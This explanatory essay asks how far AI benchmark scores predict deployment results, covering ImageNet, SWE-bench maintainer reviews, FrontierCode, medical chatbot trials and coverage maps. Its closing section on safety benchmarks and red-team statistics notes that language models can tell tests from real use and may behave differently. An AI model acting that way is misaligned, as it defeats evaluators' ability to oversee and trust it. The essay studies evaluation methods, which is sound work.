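When scores don't support a broad inference, they may still support a narrower one. ImageNet's scores seemed to show that models were getting better at classifying images in general. When researchers rebuilt the dataset by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will make mistakes elsewhere.

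Inferences from low scores also depend on assumptions. In 2017, 160 teams used a survey of more than 4,200 families to predict six outcomes, such as teenagers' school grades. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Inferring from this that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable requires assuming that the survey recorded the facts that matter, and interviewers later found important ones that it had missed. One child, for example, had better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Similarly, inferring from a low coding score that a system is bad at fixing bugs requires assuming that the tests were fair.

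The manager also has to decide whether to buy the system, which requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, say that a rule for acting on scores should reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly, and avoid harmful effects on the wider system. Suppose each accepted change saves an engineer two hours and each rejected one wastes half an hour of a maintainer's time. Out of 100 changes, the 32 accepted would save 64 hours and the 68 rejected would waste 34, for a net gain of 30 hours. If an accepted change saved only one hour, the company would lose two hours instead, even though the forecast of 32% would be equally accurate. Neither calculation includes possible wider effects, such as junior engineers no longer getting the easy bugs they used to learn from.

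Test theorists disagree about whether "validity" should cover decisions like this one. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word now refers to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it in a certain way. Shepard defends the definition that combines them. For benchmarks, gathering both kinds of support matters more than giving them one name. The manager could be right about the 32% and still be wrong to buy the system, and that mistake is easier to find when the meaning of the score and the decision to buy are examined separately.

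### Matching the evidence to the claim

The manager would need different evidence to support a different claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build their approach to AI evaluation around this point. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't.

Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might claim that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook. This is a claim about a criterion, and it needs fairly little further support because many of the same techniques are useful for both. The claim that the system has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning is about a construct, and it needs much more support.

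Salaudeen and colleagues match the evidence to the claim roughly as follows. A claim about the very thing the benchmark measures mainly needs evidence that the tasks cover it properly and that the result holds outside the test setting (external validity). A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that benchmark scores predict that criterion. A claim about a construct needs evidence that the benchmark captures all the parts of the construct, agrees with other measures of it, and can be told apart from measures of other things, such as memory. They regard an explicit network of AI abilities as vital for claims about constructs, and say that nobody has yet produced one.

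The same coding score therefore supports some claims better than others. "The system can fix clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects" is close to what SWE-bench Verified measures. "Our maintainers will accept its work" is about a different criterion, so the manager needs evidence that the score predicts acceptance. "It is a good software engineer" is about a construct that includes judgement, design and dealing with colleagues, and the benchmark provides little evidence about most of these.

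Salaudeen and colleagues argue that critics often dismiss benchmarks too early, because a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower, useful claim. They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Because experts wrote the questions, GPQA is reasonable evidence of how accurately a system answers similar questions, although some topics may be missing and other formats could give different results. It is much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. The distinction also has legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and systemic risk is very different from what a set of questions directly measures.

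### From success rates to a deployment

Part of the step from a benchmark to a deployment context can be made exact. Suppose that we divide the work into types, such as short and long tasks. Let $w_k$ be the share of tasks in the deployment that are of type $k$, and let $r_k$ be the system's success rate on that type. Its overall success rate is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

This is a weighted average. The shares $w_k$ describe the deployment, and the manager can estimate them from her own records. She takes the rates $r_k$ from the benchmark, which is legitimate only if the system succeeds as often on each type of task in use as it does in the test.

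Suppose that they do carry over, and that two systems have the success rates in the first two columns of this table.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Success where 80% of tasks are short | Success where 30% of tasks are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 74% | 59% |

System A's 78% is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30$, and the other figures are calculated in the same way. A leads by four points where most tasks are short, and B leads by eleven where most are long. The systems are the same in both cases, and every measurement is correct. If $s$ is the share of short tasks, A's lead is $0.1s - 0.2(1 - s)$, so A leads only when more than two thirds of the tasks are short. Which system is better therefore depends on the mix of tasks, unless one system does better on every type.

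A buyer who sees only the overall score can't make this correction. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's tasks are short and a system scores 78%. It might have succeeded on 97.5% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, or on 72.5% of the short tasks and all of the long ones. In a deployment where 30% of the tasks are short, its success rate could be from about 29% to 92%. The benchmark's owners could replace this range with a single figure by publishing the success rate for each type of task.

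The assumption that the rates carry over is hard to satisfy, since "long" might mean two hours in the benchmark and two weeks in the company. But the manager can use the formula to work out how much error she can tolerate. If 30% of the tasks are short and A's rates stay the same, B keeps its lead unless its success rate on long tasks falls from 50% to about 34%. She may be confident that B won't do that much worse than in the test, even if she doesn't believe the 50% figure.

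Sometimes the deployment includes a type of task that the benchmark lacks altogether. Let $u$ be its share of the work, and let $S_0$ be the success rate on everything else. The success rate on the new type could be anything from 0 to 1, so all we know is that

$$(1 - u)S_0 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (1 - u)S_0 + u.$$

The gap between the bounds is exactly $u$. If a fifth of the work is of a kind the benchmark leaves out, the bounds stay a fifth of the scale apart, however many benchmark tasks the system attempts.

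Suppose that a fifth of the manager's work consists of vague requests, which the benchmark doesn't contain, and that 30% of the remaining tasks are short. System A's success rate is then between 38.4% and 58.4%, and B's is between 47.2% and 67.2%. These ranges overlap, so she can't be certain that B is better. A would overtake it by doing at least 44 points better on vague requests. More generally, if B leads by $\Delta$ on the known work, its lead is safe whenever $(1 - u)\Delta$ is greater than $u$, or equivalently when

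$$u < \frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta}.$$

A small amount of untested work can put a narrow leaderboard lead in doubt. An eleven-point lead is in doubt once the missing type makes up almost 10% of the work, and a four-point lead is in doubt once it makes up almost 4%.

The manager may not need to know the success rate precisely, though. If she would adopt any system that succeeds on at least 45% of tasks, her evidence supports adopting B, because the lower bound on its success rate is 47.2%. She can't tell whether A meets her threshold, because its success rate could be above or below 45%.

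### When the evidence settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, make this idea general. Let $E$ be the evidence that a benchmark records about each candidate, where a candidate might be an AI system, a chemical or a material. Let $D$ be the right decision about that candidate. They call the benchmark complete for the decision if there is some rule $\phi$ that gives the right decision from the evidence alone, so that

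$$D = \phi(E) \quad\text{for every candidate.}$$

A rule can give every candidate the right decision from the evidence alone only if candidates with the same evidence always require the same decision, because the rule gives them the same one. When that condition holds, we can write the rule by listing each possible result next to its decision. A single pair of candidates with the same evidence but different right decisions therefore proves that the evidence is missing something.

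Such a pair is easy to construct from the earlier example. System A scores 78% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are short. Suppose system C also scores 78%, but succeeds at that same rate on both short and long tasks. A company that needs a success rate of at least 50% on a workload where 30% of the tasks are short should reject A, which would succeed on 48%, and accept C. The company couldn't work this out from the overall score. Calculating the score's margin of error more carefully wouldn't help, because anything calculated from the same evidence will be the same for both systems. The company needs new evidence, and in this case the separate success rates for short and long tasks would be enough.

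Mansouri and Arai looked for such pairs in Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests on chemicals. They treated the results of seven tests as the benchmark and the result of an eighth, for a stress response in cells, as the decision. Of the chemicals, 97.9% had the same seven results as at least one other chemical that differed on the eighth. In a smaller study of image classifiers, the benchmark used clean images and the question was whether the classifier would also work on blurred or damaged ones. A median of 22.7% of cases were ambiguous.

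A simulation showed that a model can perform well on a benchmark and still be of little use for the decision at hand. The model with the smallest benchmark error gave enough information to decide on only 6 of its top 100 candidates. A less accurate model gave enough for all 100 of its own, because it captured the property that mattered in deployment.

They also tested a remedy, deciding only when the evidence was conclusive and otherwise taking the missing measurement. The rule made an immediate decision for only 0.66% of the chemicals in Tox21 and 2.46% of the materials in JARVIS, a collection of data on materials. For all the others, the researchers looked up the very result they were trying to predict, so errors were bound to fall. Among the materials, the share of wrong decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128%, and among the chemicals it fell from 1.19% to 0.027%. The more useful finding is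 that, for the materials, the extra measurement was worth taking if it cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. For the chemicals, where wrong decisions were already rare, it had to cost less than about 1.2% as much.

In another test, the method chose which extra measurement to take for 187 materials. The measurement it chose settled 72.0% of cases, compared with 15.1% for the alternative. But the chosen measurement was a second calculation of the property in question, with a correlation of 0.98, and the alternative was an artificial variable that the researchers had based on the original benchmark. Any useful method would have passed this test, so the result is fairly weak evidence for this one.

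The figures for mixed groups also depend on how finely one divides the evidence, so they need care. One exception among ten thousand chemicals makes a whole group mixed. In one of the materials audits, the researchers sorted the predictions into 20 bands with a median of 12,848 entries each, and typically no band was free of exceptions. When they compared each entry only with its ten nearest neighbours, the evidence settled about a quarter of cases. If every candidate had a slightly different score, each would form its own group and the benchmark would automatically count as complete. Mansouri and Arai therefore also report how much the evidence reduces errors. In Tox21, someone who used the seven tests as well as possible would still make 85% as many errors as someone who always gave the more common answer. This result is more informative than the 97.9%.

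None of these audits involved language models, and their rates of wrong decisions come from particular datasets, so the rates may differ elsewhere. A coding benchmark would also be harder to audit this way, because the manager would need results from real projects for several systems with similar scores, and the systems might be out of date by the time she had them. Although one good pair would be enough to show that the benchmark is incomplete, she couldn't conclude that it is complete just because she hadn't found one.

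### Prediction without representation

In practice, the validity view and the fit view lead people to check many of the same things. The rule that converts passing fixes into accepted ones is what Frigg and Nguyen call a key, and the table above lists it as an assumption. The requirement that success rates carry over is a claim about how well the benchmark matches the deployment. Parker's adequacy for a purpose is also a property of a use of a model rather than of the model alone, much as validity is a property of an inference.

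The two views differ on whether a benchmark has to represent its deployment context. On the fit view, a benchmark is about some target and can match it well or badly. The validity view doesn't require a benchmark to be about anything. The employer can use her block test if its scores predict output, even though the test isn't about the assembly line in any interesting sense. It also doesn't matter whether anyone has declared or licensed a benchmark as a representation of clinical work. If a hospital had good evidence that scores on a medical licensing exam predicted how well AI systems look after patients, it could rely on those scores, even though the medical boards designed the exam for people.

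If scores on a set of chess puzzles predicted, for many systems, how many fixes a company's maintainers accept, the manager would be entitled to use the puzzles, and the objection that chess doesn't represent software engineering would be irrelevant. But she wouldn't know why the prediction worked, so she couldn't tell whether to keep trusting the scores if the company changed programming languages or developers started training their systems on chess. When a benchmark's tasks are real bugs, she can at least see what they have in common with her own work and reasonably guess which changes would make the scores useless.

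## How well capability benchmarks predict results in use

People who rely on a benchmark to predict results in use need a record of how often its scores have been right. Researchers have started to build one for capability benchmarks, which test what a system can do and not whether it is safe. They usually change one thing about the test, such as the images in it, the judge of the answers or the person using the system, and measure how much the results change.

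### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same public ImageNet test images for most of a decade. Many suspected that models did well partly because their builders had kept whatever worked on those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) checked this by rebuilding the test with new photographs from the same website, labelled by paid workers. As noted earlier, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, while the ranking of models largely held.

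The latest winners lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas they should have lost the most if builders had been fitting their models to the old ones. Each point of progress on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably a little harder. When they used only the images that labellers had agreed on most readily, the drop disappeared. The choice of photographs could therefore change accuracy by more than ten points while barely affecting the ranking.

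In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from results like this that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, ranks models much as ImageNet does, and ImageNet's ranking holds on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designing it to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Accuracy figures don't carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

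These comparisons are all between benchmarks, so they don't show that the best model on ImageNet was also the best in a factory or a hospital. The ImageNot result is also about model designs, which the researchers retrained on the new data. A company that buys a finished model and uses it on its own photographs is relying on the trained model to work on new data without retraining.

### Why language models are harder to rank

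Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, and evaluators can't tell how much of it resembled the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared. This helps a researcher who wants to compare the models' underlying ability, but it is less useful to the manager, who will use the model as it is sold.

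Another difficulty is that leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, because language models can attempt almost anything. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models on each of five tasks and averages the ranks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now someone adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads even though neither model has changed.

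Hardt argues that the ranking becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes of this kind as the tasks become more varied. This is a problem for the fit view, because a varied set of tasks is usually closer to real work. According to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Hardt now considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

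### Asking the maintainers

METR measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores depend on grading fixes with automated tests instead of maintainer review. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests.

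The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI results by 68%, so that a model whose fixes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even on this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes. Some rejected fixes only had poor style, but others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

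The manager's key used made-up numbers, assuming that maintainers accept 70% of passing fixes and 5% of failing ones. METR's results put these rates closer to 50% and 4%, although the 4% is based on a single case among 27 issues. With these rates, a score of 60% corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 31%, compared with 44% in the earlier illustration.

Even 31% probably overstates the share of AI fixes her maintainers will accept. METR's adjustment makes sense for comparing AI fixes with human ones, because reviewers who reject a third of human fixes are evidently strict or inconsistent. But her maintainers may be strict and inconsistent too. Without the adjustment, the average gap is about 35 points, so a score of 60% would suggest an acceptance rate closer to 25%.

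Each model had a single attempt, which is harsher than real life, where a human contributor normally gets comments and another try. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the study more lenient. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of better work, and suspects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults. Today's systems are also much stronger than the five it studied.

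It is still unclear whether the gap grows as models improve. In METR's data, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error several times as large.

In the study, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. This is a reason to be careful with rankings, because such a difference can reverse them, as in the earlier example of the system with tidier code.

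### Building the maintainer into the score

A benchmark could instead grade fixes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, has built one that tries to do this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed "blocking" criteria, which a change must meet for them to accept it. A fix that fails any of these scores zero. Other fixes are scored on how many of the criteria they meet, weighted by importance and including lesser ones such as readability.

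Programs check some of the criteria, for example by running the AI system's tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges style. One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so ordinary tests of it would have passed the fix. The fix still failed, because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of each long warning.

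Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks from more projects, and gives systems short, informal requests that leave out many details. The best score at its launch in October was 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores are averages of partial marks, not the acceptance rates that the manager wants. A fix that clears every blocking criterion can still lose marks for style, so the share of fixes that clear them all must be at least as high as the score. If fixes that clear them earned 90% of the marks on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% of fixes were good enough to merge.

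FrontierCode may also reject fixes that real maintainers would accept, so its scores could be too low as forecasts of acceptance, whereas those on SWE-bench Verified were too high. In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers repeatedly found flaws in the originals, including a security hole. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark, but this is Cognition's own analysis. A more convincing check would be to repeat METR's study by giving a sample of graded fixes to maintainers who did not help write the criteria.

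Cognition ran eight models on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the previous version, which allows a comparison like the one Recht and colleagues made for ImageNet.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
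| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The ranking stayed mostly the same, with 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which dropped from third place to sixth. Cognition published this result even though SWE-2 is its own model. The model's training may have suited the older tasks particularly well, or it may be worse at large changes.

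The size of the differences between models changed from the old version to the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on the old version and by 17 on the new. Someone comparing them on the old scores would have correctly identified the better model for the new tasks, but might have decided the extra quality wasn't worth paying for.

Rankings are also less stable between benchmarks from different makers. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on four coding benchmarks. SWE-2 came first with 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3%, 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 came second on three benchmarks and sixth on the other. SWE-1.7 was last on all four and was the only model whose position never changed.

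Weak models usually do poorly on every test, but the order of the top models depends on which test is used. Buyers mostly choose among the top models, so rankings help them less than the overall agreement between tests suggests.

### From accepted code to finished software

A company that buys a coding system wants better software, or the same software sooner. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This bears on an assumption people make after reading a benchmark score, that a system which does more coding will produce correspondingly more software. It can't show that any score was wrong, because the study didn't test a benchmark.

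The gap could arise even if the code was good. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and talking to customers. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%, the time for a release falls to $0.64 + 0.36/2.8 \approx 0.77$ of what it was, and the team can make 30% more releases. The numbers are only an illustration, and poor code may also contribute to the gap. But even if a benchmark predicted acceptance perfectly, the company would learn little from it about the work that takes up the other 64% of the time.

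In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though the best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The tools have improved so much since then that they may no longer slow developers down. The result still shows that a model can get a respectable benchmark score without benefiting the people who use it.

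### Chatbots with people attached

In a randomized trial, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make use of a chatbot's medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

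When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in 34% of cases and chose the right course of action in 44%, no better than the control group.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to identify the sources of the 61-point drop. They made the benchmark more like the trial one step at a time.

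| Test conditions | Correct condition | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's full description, one question | 95% | |
| A member of the public's description, one question | 83% | 12 |
| A conversation with a member of the public | 64% | 19 |
| The person, instead of the chatbot, names the condition | 34% | 30 |

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two losses failures of "task assumptions", which are assumptions that conversations in the test resemble conversations in use. Researchers can check these assumptions by collecting real conversations, and can fix failures by building a better benchmark. The last loss comes from an "outcome assumption", which concerns what happens after the conversation. The paper gives the example of a patient who ignores a chatbot that correctly suspects appendicitis. No set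 of questions and answers can show how often patients do this. On these figures, at best about half of the people whose chatbot found the right condition then named it themselves.

The split is rougher than it looks in the table. Taking the steps in a different order could change the 12 and the 19, and the 30 is the remainder. Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration from one study, and it covers only one of the trial's two measures. For the other measure, the course of action, the whole gap was 12 points and the chatbots' own answers were wrong nearly half the time, so better medical judgement might have helped more than better communication.

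The trial that Raman and colleagues treat as deployment was itself a stand-in for it, because the participants were acting out written scenarios. Someone with real chest pain knows things about it that no script contains, and has a much stronger reason to listen to the answer. The chatbots were also models from 2024, and a better one might close some of the gap by asking for missing details. Raman and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses would still need proper evaluation, which is true but doesn't show how large the gap is now.

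Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions with a language model's help and thought the resulting notes were better. But they became no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them, so an evaluation based on their opinions would have made the model look successful.

Trials like these measure how having the AI changes what people do, which fixed tests can't. But each trial covers a particular model and group of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers may update a model during a trial, and that people in the control group may use AI on their own. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, while a trial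 may be out of date before it is published. It seems sensible to use trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to results for people, and benchmarks to assess new models, provided that someone occasionally checks whether the relationship still holds.

### Writing the assumptions on a card

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a short document in which its designers answer factual questions: who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the information needed, whether the system gets one question or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score records. The designers fill in the card once and don't have to foresee how people will use the benchmark. Someone planning a deployment then adds a column to record whether each answer holds in her setting.

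For the chatbot test in the Oxford trial, the designers would write that seven experienced doctors wrote and reviewed the examples, and that the chatbot makes the final decision. A clinic planning to offer the chatbot to patients would write "no" beside the first statement, because patients will describe their own symptoms. It would also write "no" beside the second.

The clinic would next collect a small sample of real conversations and measure how much the chatbot's performance drops on them. It could then improve the chatbot or find a closer benchmark. Once the drop was acceptably small, the clinic would rank the outcome assumptions by importance and run studies with people to test those that existing research doesn't settle. This order makes sense because collecting conversations costs much less than running those studies.

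A BenchmarkCard is close to the list of assumptions in a validity argument. It mainly helps by dividing the work between designers, who know how they made the test, and deployers, who know their own setting. Nobody has yet shown that the cards change anyone's decisions. Some assumptions are also hard to assign to either group, because testing them requires data on both conversations and outcomes, or takes many years.

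Raman and colleagues make an exception for fields such as coding, where they say evaluations are representative of deployment because a system can work in an isolated copy of its real environment. METR's results count against this. A program can run the code in the copy, but the maintainer who decides whether to merge it is outside, just as the patient is. A card for SWE-bench Verified would need to record the assumption that passing the tests is the final decision, and the manager would have to mark that assumption as false.

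### Real commissions

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) aims to resemble real work more closely by testing AI systems on 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Each system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

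The index fits real work better than most benchmarks in two respects. Nobody invented the tasks to suit a scoring program, and people judge the finished product as a client would. But the client never answers questions or asks for revisions. The index also leaves out work that depends on dealing with people, such as tutoring or managing a team, and it doesn't test whether an AI can win the commission or find out what the client wants.

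The score counts projects, so a small logo and a month of animation have equal weight. If systems do better on the small projects, 41.3% of the projects could account for much less than 41.3% of the money. The rise from 2.5% also shows how quickly an absolute figure goes out of date. A design agency that used the first result to plan for 2027 would have underestimated the score of the systems now available by a factor of more than sixteen.

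OpenAI's benchmark GDPval takes a similar approach to a wider range of jobs. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy based its tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job. Both judgements seem reasonable, though they are based on the tasks themselves and not on what happened when companies used the systems.

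### Work that no benchmark covers

A benchmark provides little evidence about work it leaves out, however well it fits the work it contains. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much work benchmarks for AI agents leave out. They had a language model match a large sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the work done in them. When they checked 90 of the matches by hand, people and the model agreed about nine times in ten.

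The benchmark tasks that Wang and colleagues examined were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Computer-based work in other fields received little attention. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers choose tasks that are easy to state and check, which would explain why so many involve programming. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, despite having only 220 public tasks.

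Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, uses a similar method and reaches a starker conclusion. Mercor found that 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks had at least five matching prompts in the 29 benchmarks it examined. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. For example, the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

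Mercor has a commercial interest in gaps like these because it sells evaluations and training data. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million to expand this business. Mercor also acknowledges that its choices tend to understate coverage, because it left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and limited how many it took from each field. The 90% is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate. The academic study independently supports the general picture, with an equally clear imbalance towards programming.

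Both maps depend on O*NET being a good list of what people do. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), Stanford researchers interviewed workers in just six occupations and found 79 tasks that O*NET lacks. A match on either map means only that a prompt and a job share a description. For example, a prompt that asks for advice on a contract counts towards "advise clients", even though it involves no client who could misunderstand the advice.

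### Which predictions hold up best

Some evidence suggests benchmarks can predict people's preferences very well. *MixEval* (Ni et al., 2024) collected questions that people had asked on the web and matched each to a similar question from existing benchmarks, so that the mix resembled what users want to know. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This supports the fit view, since the improvement came from matching the mix of questions to real use. However, the correlation is between rankings, and the models ranked varied widely in ability. Votes also record which answer users liked, which can differ from which answer helped, as the health workers' notes showed.

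Benchmarks predict the ranking of systems most reliably, because rankings don't change when errors affect every system alike, as with harder photographs or strict maintainers. Rankings are least reliable when systems have similar scores, so a buyer can trust a large lead across several benchmarks more than a narrow lead on one.

The rate of success on real tasks is harder to predict, but people can correct the estimate with modest effort. METR needed only four maintainers to show that the test scores were too high. Evaluators can also learn a lot from logs, the step-by-step records of what a system did during a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from a benchmark in which AI agents handle airline customers' requests. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the best agents look much less reliable than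 they were. The logs also showed mistakes that the scores did not reflect and that would probably have been disastrous with real customers.

Benchmark scores are even weaker predictors of how well people do when they use a system. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots gave excellent answers, but the people who received them did not measurably benefit. One trial isn't enough to establish that this is typical. It is also unclear whether patients would have done better with a higher-scoring chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare several chatbots with clearly different scores in the same trial.

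There is even less evidence on whether benchmark scores predict final outcomes, such as released software or patients who get the right test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the effect of AI on programmers' work, and Abaluck and colleagues measured the effect of a language model's help on health workers' decisions. Neither study shows whether a system that scores ten points higher would have produced a better outcome. A company with several teams could start to answer this by randomly assigning each team one of two systems with different scores and counting what each team releases over the next few months.

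## Whether safety benchmarks can stand for deployment

A manager can check a coding score against her maintainers' decisions within a few weeks. Safety benchmarks, which test for unwanted conduct such as deceiving a user or deleting files without permission, are much harder to check. If her coding system deletes something important once in every 10,000 tasks, she could watch it work for months without seeing this happen, and a single deletion might do more harm than all its rejected fixes.

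Besides the rarity of some harms, three things make it hard to tell whether a safety benchmark predicts deployment. Developers often use these benchmarks to decide on deployments that don't exist yet, such as giving a new model tools that no earlier model has had, so they can't compare the results with how the model behaves in use. Some users also look for failures on purpose. If one wording in a million gets a model to give dangerous advice, ordinary users will almost never use it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it. Finally, a language model can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently as a result.

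Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions that determine what a company can conclude from a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Statistical sufficiency means that there are enough trials to detect the harm. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent those the model will receive in deployment. Structural generalization means that the model passes because it avoids the harm in general, not because it has learned to refuse the particular prompts in the test.

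### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent chances to misbehave and it never does. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The clean run is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials is $3/n$, so testers would need about three million clean trials to bring that bound down to one in a million. Even then, the bound applies to deployment only if the trials resemble real use.

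Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would complete a test without giving a harmful answer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result on 2,100 prompts | Trials needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
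| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
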